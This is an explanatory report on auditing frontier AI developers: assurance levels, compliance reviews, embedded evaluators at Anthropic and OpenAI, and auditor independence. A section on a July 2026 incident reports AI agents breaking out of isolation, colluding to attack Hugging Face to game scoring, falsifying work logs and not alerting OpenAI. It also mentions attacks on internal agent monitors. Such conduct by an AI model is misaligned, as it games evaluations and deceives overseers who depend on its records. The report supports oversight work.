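Each kind of check can find problems that the others miss. Automated monitoring can detect within minutes that a filter is off, while an annual visit would probably miss a filter that was off for only a weekend. But interviews during that visit might reveal that staff are afraid to report problems, which monitoring can't detect.

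The paper also proposes "live certification", in which a certificate lists the conditions it depends on. The bank's certificate might cover one version of the model, with a particular filter setting and no internet access. If the developer connected the model to the internet, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditor had reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval when changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

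Deciding which changes matter is difficult, and nobody has agreed on a threshold. Developers update their systems too often for an auditor to review every change, but an auditor who reviewed only new models would miss altered instructions and filters. Outsiders can detect some changes with tools such as stampr-AI, which compares "fingerprints" of a model's responses over time. But researchers have hardly studied whether such tools can detect changes to a model's instructions or filters, which could matter as much to the bank as a new model.

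Even policies that are supposed to change slowly can change quickly. An annual review of Anthropic completed in January 2026 would have described a pledge to pause development that the company replaced a month later. A change to a safety framework should therefore trigger a new check, just as a new model does.

### Checking a company against its own rules

Homewood and colleagues proposed a narrower exercise in May 2025, the third-party compliance review, in which an outsider assesses whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They leave the question of whether the framework is good enough to a separate "adequacy review". Brundage worked on both this proposal and the assurance levels. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

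The reviewer first has to turn promises into things it can check. Suppose a framework promises that a model's safety case will remain accurate after release. The developer could support this with specific controls, such as naming two people to monitor the case, reviewing possible threats every quarter, and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random selection of controls and records whether each is in place. Alternatively, it can grade the developer's processes on a five-step maturity scale, usually with the middle step as the target. It can also judge the promises as written, which takes the least work but leaves the most room for argument.

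The evidence determines how much the reviewer can conclude. Organisation charts and board minutes show how the company intends to govern itself. Internal reports and approval emails show whether the procedures exist, and interviews and observation show whether staff follow them. To check whether the technical safeguards are in place and working, the reviewer needs system logs, test results and access to the models. Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three versions of the review.

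| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four accounting firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | Big Four firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Charts, minutes and public documents | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also observation of daily work, logs and models |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
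| Effect of failing | No delay | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until the company complies in key areas |
| Frequency | As the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to conduct reviews and protect secrets but have little experience of frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR know frontier AI but generally have little experience of conducting reviews and protecting secrets, so the more ambitious version combines the two. The minimalist version would be of almost no use to the bank because it would show only that accountants had read some documents.

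A compliance review addresses a question that people can answer, because the developer has already written the rules. It may also bring problems to light inside the company. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers things they haven't told senior managers, though they may keep quiet if they fear retaliation or stand to gain from a release. Illinois has since made independent audits of developers' compliance programmes mandatory, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains.

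A company with poor rules can still pass. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's framework, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Anthropic would comply with that wording whether or not it consulted anyone. They would replace such wording with commitments that specify when the company must act, and ask reviewers to point out promises too vague to check. A developer with strict, precise rules is more likely to fail than one with vague rules, so publishing only the overall result could reward vagueness.

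The term "compliance review" describes what the auditor is asking, and the assurance level describes how sure the auditor is of the answer. The bank needs to know both, because a reviewer could check compliance from a few documents or from years of close observation.

### Objections and answers

Besides the auditor's fee, an audit takes up the time of managers, engineers and lawyers. Homewood and colleagues point out that some of these costs are the same however small the review, which makes them harder for smaller companies to bear. In the invented example of the bank's two suppliers, the careful developer could spend up to $2 million on proof of quality without making a loss on the contract. That would cover AAL-1 and perhaps AAL-2, but AAL-3 would make sense only if many customers shared the cost. Brundage and colleagues answer that cheaper audits are enough for smaller risks and that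 automation should reduce costs, but they concede that more dangerous models may need so much extra testing that the savings disappear.

A bad audit may be worse than none if people trust it. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that competing auditors will put speed and cost ahead of safety. He is criticizing a proposal for government-licensed verifiers whose approval would partly protect developers from liability. He compares these verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could go to another agency if one wouldn't give the top rating. Punishment came years later and was too small to threaten the agencies' survival.

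Brundage and colleagues share much of this worry. They cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, and warn against giving companies broad protection from liability in return for shallow audits. They want an independent body to inspect the auditors, changes to how auditors are paid, and reports that state their level, scope and exclusions. Such reports would be clearly labelled, as the rating agencies' scale was. The labels will help an insurer that reads the whole report, but they will do less for the public if a developer advertises that it is "independently audited" and mentions AAL-1 only in the small print.

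An audit also has no effect unless somebody acts on it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The assurance levels don't oblige a company to fix what an auditor finds. Brundage and colleagues present auditing as a complement to regulation, and hope that insurers and government buyers will demand good results. Homewood and colleagues address this more directly in their stronger versions, which delay some of the company's actions until it complies.

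The most serious objection for now is that auditors, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, have no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI. An AAL-2 auditor could be quite sure that a developer followed its release procedure even though nobody has decided whether the procedure is good enough. The levels are also only sketches, as the paper says, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both claim AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body to define the levels more exactly. Meanwhile, auditors would judge companies against the law, industry good practice and the companies' own policies, and researchers would measure whether auditors given the same evidence reach the same conclusion.

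Governments are only beginning to address the lack of standards for AI audits. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California's governor had asked a group of experts to advise him in November on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit. Until such standards exist, auditors will have to negotiate many of them with the companies they audit.

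Some supporters of the scheme would benefit from a bigger market for audits, including the authors who work for evaluators or an insurer. Another is the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account and, according to The Decoder, gave AVERI money. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* explains that AVERI aims to help set standards, not to sell audits. That removes the most direct conflict, but an organisation founded to promote auditing is still unlikely to conclude that less auditing is needed.

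The authors' proposals that would create demand for audits, such as requiring one before a government buys AI for health or defence, deserve the most scepticism. Their account of what audits miss deserves more trust, because it works against their interests. A firm that sells AAL-1 audits gains nothing when its customers learn that the auditor accepted most of the company's statements without checking them.

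## What happens when outside evaluators work inside a developer?

An AAL-2 audit depends on records and interviews that only the developer can provide. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. A bank or a regulator gains little from what these evaluators see unless the evaluators can publish it, and most of the arguments have been about publication.

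### The terms OpenAI set in 2025

Outside evaluators usually tested models under contracts that the developer wrote. OpenAI's post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (19 November 2025) included extracts from such contracts. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. OpenAI offered every tester compensation, in money or free use of its models, though some declined it. The company said that compensation never depended on the results.

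The extracts defined "confidential information" very broadly, to include the tester's own work, anything an unreleased model produced, and the terms of the contract. A tester who found that an unreleased model could help with a cyberattack would therefore have needed OpenAI's written permission to warn the bank, or even to tell it which clause prevented the warning. The restriction eased once OpenAI released the model, but evaluators often test early versions, or versions without safeguards, that the public never gets. One extract ended the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the bank would probably be using a different model.

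OpenAI had good reason to check facts, since testers can misread results, but it could have pointed out errors without holding a veto. It named reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that came out after its review. These show that OpenAI approved some publications, but outsiders can't know what it refused or what testers never submitted.

METR obtained somewhat better terms in early 2026, when several developers took part in a pilot risk assessment. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR sent each company a draft a week before publication to notify it, not to seek its approval. But the companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have withdrawn partway through for any reason. METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about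 risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting details supporting its main claims were redacted without a note.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved and why. Their findings appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which also describes in unusual detail the conditions they worked under. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

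The plan was for a single two-day visit at the end of July. After the investigators questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, the company invited them back for two days in early August. They then pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set on a third visit in mid-August. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including their raw written reasoning.

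The extra visits improved the findings. The investigators had thought a recurring word in the messages was the name of a phase in the agents' project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of assignments to others. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the report might have misdescribed how the agents organised themselves.

About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The attack seemed aimed more at finding out how the exercise would score them than at stealing the answers. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. This is worrying for a bank that plans to let agents supervise each other.

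It is hard to tell exactly which facts became public because of the outside investigators. One of them wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that their work began a week before OpenAI gave a conference talk about the incident. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as theirs, and drew partly on their work. But SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* credited the outside report with details of how the agents communicated that OpenAI had not already presented.

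### What the investigators couldn't check

OpenAI limited the scope to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation, and its planned fixes. The evaluators could therefore explain much of what the agents had done, but they couldn't judge whether OpenAI had made a repeat less likely, which a customer would most want to know. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they couldn't confirm its claims.

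The amount of material was another problem. If all three investigators worked on all six days, each would have had to read about 70 very long records a day. They gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The data also lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. Many agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.

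Some of the records were also false. The agents had wrongly believed that the scoring system would read the records of their work, so they looked for ways to alter them. In about 7% of the records that the investigators evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. All the falsification the investigators found was on a small scale, but it matters because auditors at any level rely on logs, and the agents under investigation had edited some of them.

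The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name as intellectual property. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where noted in the report.

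The investigators also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive claims, and they deserve credit for disclosing the pressure. A promise of editorial independence wouldn't remove it, because investigators would still depend on developers to invite them. By contrast, when an airliner crashes in the United States, a federal board investigates whether or not the airline agrees.

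### The argument over publication

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

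Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

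OpenAI's denial doesn't rule out broad control over what evaluators publish. If "confidential" still means what it meant in the 2025 contracts, a company that can redact everything confidential has little need to approve the full text. The new contracts may define the word more narrowly, but an evaluator should get the narrower definition in writing before starting work.

Companies mainly fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. Thieves can also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its public systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. As precautions, developers and evaluators discussed having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded in one company from working at another at the same time.

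Both precautions would make the evaluations worse. An engineer is less likely to admit that a safety test went badly if a colleague is taking notes. Barring people from working at two companies at once is easier to defend, since it protects secrets without restricting what anyone can ask. It would still be a heavy burden on METR, which works with both companies and, according to CNBC, has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

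In September, evaluators published a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits.

### Anthropic's three tiers

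Anthropic announced its own arrangement the next day. As Reuters reported, the company is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may publicly dispute | None named |
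| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems, roughly equivalent to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions on narrowly defined grounds, and METR can publicly question those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, summarising a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

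These terms are much better than OpenAI's from 2025. They also meet part of what METR asked for the day before, since the public can learn that Anthropic removed something and that METR objected. But encouraging staff to talk is weaker than guaranteeing private interviews, and a right to publish loses much of its value if negotiating redactions takes months.

Reuters lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the neural network) as off limits to METR, but UA.News lists the same three as the categories that Anthropic can ask METR to remove from its publications. If METR can study the architecture but not publish it, the restriction does little to hinder its review. If METR can't see the architecture, it will have trouble checking some of Anthropic's arguments. In March, for example, METR reviewed the claim that Claude has limited ability to reason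 without writing its reasoning down, and that ability depends partly on the architecture.

SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. A company can reasonably want to get to know an evaluator before trusting it with secrets. But the company whose report SecureBio is judging also decides how much independence SecureBio gets, and a very critical review might not help SecureBio get more.

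Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and talking to Hugging Face. In September Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator, though the details of access and reporting were still undecided. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have "very privileged access" but know "that it comes at a cost". Without agreed standards, she said, the companies' control over access gives them leverage over what evaluators report. A right to dispute redactions in public is most useful to an evaluator that can risk upsetting the developer.

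### How fast is Anthropic moving?

On 5 November, METR published a study of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic had started the project before it agreed to embed evaluators, and treats the two as separate. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. It received test scores for unreleased models and the company's estimates of their progress, and interviewed researchers.

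METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause, and guessed that much of the acceleration came from using AI to develop AI. It found no convincing evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or new methods would become a significant bottleneck within 12 months, but said its view had changed during the work and that it might have missed something. It also warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, in which case its estimate would overstate the overall acceleration.

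Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions also prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates. METR said publicly that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, largely conceded the point. He wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing what was driving the acceleration could show others how to go faster.

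The roadmap argument has some merit, since even people who fear rapid progress might not want every developer to learn how to achieve it. The commercial argument concerns Anthropic's advantage, and the company was preparing to go public at the time. Readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence was withheld for each reason. Neither reason justifies withholding the full report from everyone, because a regulator bound to secrecy could read it without creating either problem.

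### Comparing METR's figure with Anthropic's

Anthropic had made its own statements about acceleration, but they were about different things. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI help made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In September Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was now the main driver of progress, but he didn't say how much faster it made that progress.

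| Statement | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, August: less than twice as fast | Research with AI's help and the same research without it |
| METR, November: about twice as fast | The models' rate of improvement now and a year earlier |

Both figures could be right. Suppose that AI makes research 1.5 times as fast as it would otherwise be, that a year ago it made no difference, and that the company has also hired more researchers, which speeds up progress by another third. The models would then improve 1.5 × 1.33 = 2 times as fast as they did a year earlier, although AI's contribution on its own is well below double. (These numbers are invented.)

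A reader with only the two published figures therefore had no grounds to accuse Anthropic of understating the acceleration. METR had read both the public and private versions of the August report and seen other internal data, and it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This is probably the study's most useful result for a relying party, because it shows that an outsider found a developer's published account too mild and the developer let it say so.

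METR (2026) had already raised this subject in its May review of Anthropic's February report. It objected to Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey, citing the survey's small sample, framing and lack of detail, as well as earlier research showing that people answer such questions poorly. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a lot before AI fully automated it. The test scores of unreleased models are better evidence than employees' impressions, but the public can see even less of them.

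### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company depend on its staff to tell them where to look. In early October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson called violations of its policies "on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result.

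OpenAI disputed this characterisation, CNBC reported. The company said working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work, and that it was completing contracts with outside assessors.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and the two accounts overlap. An employee who gives an evaluator a confidential document may be both helping the evaluation and breaking a company rule. Companies need such rules because an employee could otherwise excuse an ordinary leak by claiming to have been helping the evaluators.

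Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now say less because they can't be sure which conversations are safe. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing a rule on what staff may tell evaluators and by letting evaluators interview staff in private. Until it does, evaluators should treat a lack of complaints from staff with some caution.

### OpenAI's four agreements

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each of the evaluators that OpenAI signed up in November will do.

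| Evaluator | Work |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect this |
| METR | Carry out separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests for the later stages of training |
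| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, to find faults and study their alignment |

Depending on the project, evaluators can use intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo will also see records of the behaviour OpenAI's systems flagged and how staff responded. These would let it check whether staff acted on a flag, which no test of the finished model could show.

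An earlier project suggests that such access is worthwhile. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the systems OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour. METR reported in October that the pair had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had successfully done the same at Anthropic earlier in the year. Nobody without inside access could have found these vulnerabilities, because customers never see the internal monitoring.

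The right to publish is less clear. ITPro reports that Goodfire will publish what it discovers, although its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI also promised reports from this first phase, but that promise doesn't establish who controls their wording. If OpenAI follows the practice it described to Reuters in October, the evaluators will be able to disclose that it made major redactions. METR has a stronger right at Anthropic, where it can also argue that a redaction is unjustified.

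Goodfire's work is also closer to consulting than to assurance. If its researchers help find faults in a model during training, they will have a stake in the result, so someone else should judge whether the finished model is safe. Transluce is in a better position because it is reviewing tests that other people designed.

### Can six people examine a whole company?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its arrangement with the supervision of large banks, where regulators station permanent examiners. Krell replied that those banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. Six researchers who have to keep up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports while designing their own tests will not be able to read everything. Krell would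 treat their findings as results from a pilot program.

Other security professionals were more positive. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement "exactly the type of oversight and transparency people have been asking for". Krell also said he would rather have it than not. (All of them work for firms that sell security services, so they may have an interest in more checking.)

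Auditors never read everything. Six people can learn a lot if they choose their own samples and staff tell them where the problems are. The Hugging Face inquiry also showed that AI can help a few people search a huge number of records, with some loss of reliability. But Krell is right that six people can't rule out problems elsewhere in the company. METR can only report what it found where it looked.

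The assurance levels make this more precise. The ratings below apply the descriptions by Brundage and colleagues to each arrangement, and are rough.

| Arrangement | Closest level | Main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Testing under OpenAI's 2025 terms | AAL-1 at most | Testers mainly saw the model, and OpenAI approved what they published |
| Hugging Face inquiry | AAL-2 for one incident | OpenAI chose the questions and supplied the data |
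| METR at Anthropic | AAL-2, with some features of AAL-3 | Six people, only weeks of work so far, and some information off limits |
| OpenAI's four agreements | AAL-2 for selected subjects | Each evaluator sees what its own project requires |

METR's work inside Anthropic could develop into an AAL-3 audit, but Anthropic would have to let METR see almost everything, and METR would need several years and many more people. Krell suggests watching whether the number of evaluators grows as the models become more capable.

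Redactions can leave a reader much less confident than the auditor. METR's November study drew on better evidence than most outside reviews, but a regulator who reads the public version has to accept its main estimate largely on trust. Trusting METR is still better than trusting Anthropic, because METR doesn't sell the model and, according to its *Featured Research*, doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, though it does accept free access to the developers' models.

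Another problem for the bank is that none of this work is about the product it is buying. Up to late November, METR's publications from inside Anthropic and OpenAI covered subjects such as the models' goals, the monitoring of internal agents and the pace of research. Those subjects matter for catastrophic risks, and an evaluator with six people is right to start there. But the bank can't learn from this work whether its own copy of the model runs with the filters that the developer tested.

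## Who pays the auditor, and can it be independent?

METR takes no payment for assessing catastrophic risks. But the bank also needs someone to check the product it is buying, and that work will probably go to firms that charge for it. In early December 2026 the large US developers had weeks left to hire outside auditors, and the companies they examined would pay them. Anthropic had acknowledged in September that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation", CNBC reported.

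### Why a paid auditor may go easy on its client

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $300,000 a year from auditing a developer, and expects to keep the contract for five more years. This year it finds that an important filter often fails. If it reports this, the developer will hire someone else next year, and the firm will lose $1.5 million in future profit. If it gives a clean report, there is a 5% chance that someone will expose it, which would cost the firm $10 million in fines, lawsuits and lost clients. The expected penalty is 0.05 × $10 million, or $500,000, so the firm gains $1 million on average by lying.

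In general, a false clean report pays when:

yearly profit × remaining years > chance of exposure × penalty

Changing one part of the example can change the result. (All the figures are invented.)

| Situation | Future profit lost by honesty | Expected penalty for a false report | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | False report |
| The firm also makes $500,000 a year from consulting for the developer | $4 million | $0.5 million | False report |
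| Rechecks raise the chance of exposure to 20% | $1.5 million | $2 million | Honest report |
| An outside body assigns and pays the auditor | None | $0.5 million | Honest report |

If only the penalty changed, it would have to exceed $30 million to deter the firm in the first row, and a small evaluator couldn't pay that. The chance of exposure may also be low in AI, because a skilled attacker may never test a weak filter.

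An auditor can be biased without being dishonest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. Such an auditor might accept an engineer's excuse for a failed test more readily than a stranger would. The paper also provides the best experimental evidence on whether changing auditors' incentives makes their audits more honest.

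### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting factories to have their emissions audited every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

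In 2009 the researchers and the state's pollution regulator randomly placed about half of 473 factories in a new scheme for two years. The rest kept the old one. Under the new scheme:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew this could happen but not when.
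- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old scheme, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. Auditors in the new scheme were 80% less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked under both schemes at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from recruiting better firms. Factories in the new scheme also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made the biggest cuts.

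The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. A separate part of the project raised government inspections from two to four a year. According to the preliminary analysis in Duflo and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), inspectors cited more factories for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from any punishment.

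### What carries over to AI

The same audit firm can behave differently when the client no longer chooses and pays it, and this is the most useful finding for AI. Gujarat already had certified auditors and a limit on how long a firm could keep a client, but false reporting was still widespread. AI developers' auditors probably need more than those two safeguards.

Rechecking will be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, where an engineer could sample the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the reading with a legal limit. METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave time horizons from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating, so a different result on a recheck wouldn't prove that the first auditor was careless or dishonest. Simpler facts, such as whether a filter was on or a release had the required approvals, are easier to recheck.

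Gujarat also had hundreds of small factories and 42 participating audit firms in the first year. Frontier AI has a handful of large developers, so even a randomly assigned auditor would expect to meet the same company again. The factories probably cleaned up because the regulator could fine them, close them or cut off their electricity. A developer that gets a bad audit under the voluntary White House accord faces nothing comparable. The central fund used money raised for the study, so the trial didn't test whether companies would accept a levy. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

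### Enron, Wirecard and Boeing

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work, including consulting. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. The two fees together were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the scandal destroyed the firm, so Andersen as a whole lost far more from leniency than it gained. But Enron mattered far more to the Houston partners who handled the account. An AI auditor's independence may therefore depend on how the people who sign the audit earn their pay and promotions, even when the developer's fee is trivial to their employer.

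The question of auditor independence applies to Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, supplies Anthropic's first embedded evaluators. Anthropic's fee must be a tiny part of Accenture's revenue. But NPR reported that Accenture has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade. Germany's audit regulator didn't penalize EY until 2023, when it fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. For several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of getting confirmation directly from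 the bank that supposedly held the money. An AI auditor should get evidence from sources the developer doesn't control. It could test the copy of the model that customers actually use, or compare the developer's account of its training runs with a cloud provider's records.

The US aviation regulator delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. An automatic system that could push the nose down relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing had made the system more powerful during development, but the officials responsible for pilot training didn't know this. Delegation was practical because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. AI developers likewise know their models best, so regulators will probably need them to run some tests, but regulators should choose the most important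 tests themselves and have outsiders repeat a sample. A change like Boeing's should also trigger a new review.

### What the public thinks an audit promises

A financial auditor gives reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, but a well-hidden fraud can escape even a careful audit. Many people assume that a clean audit means the company is well run and free of fraud. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for this difference between what the public thinks an audit establishes and what it does establish.

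Explaining an auditor's role more clearly can correct misunderstandings, but it doesn't excuse poor work. Investors who expected EY to make sure that Wirecard's cash existed understood that role correctly.

The gap could be wider in AI because the terms are less settled. The White House accord refers to "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR. An evaluator may run tests for two weeks without concluding whether the company is safe, but the public could easily take this to mean that the company has passed an audit.

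The word "independent" can also mislead. When OpenAI announced its four outside assessors in November, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of their teams and can choose which staff they talk to. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments. The assessors may still do excellent work within those limits. But it would help readers more if each report stated at the top who chose the team, who paid and what the team couldn't examine than if it used the word "independent".

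### Who the evaluators are and how they pay their staff

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Their business models vary widely. The table draws on METR's account of its funding, Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) and CNBC's reporting on Faculty.

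| Evaluator | Type | Payment from developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Accepts no money, but uses large amounts of free computing |
| Transluce | Non-profit | Allows paid evaluations if disclosed; had done none by 3 November 2026 |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission | Generally asks for a market fee, which can't depend on the result |
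| Faculty | Part of Accenture, a listed consultancy | Anthropic pays for its work directly |

METR is the best funded of the specialist non-profits for which figures are public. It said in a funding update, listed in its *Updates* on 14 August 2026, that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Donors may pay these commitments over several years, so the total isn't an annual budget. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to the tax filing that CNBC cites. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes an earlier grant of about $17 million. METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

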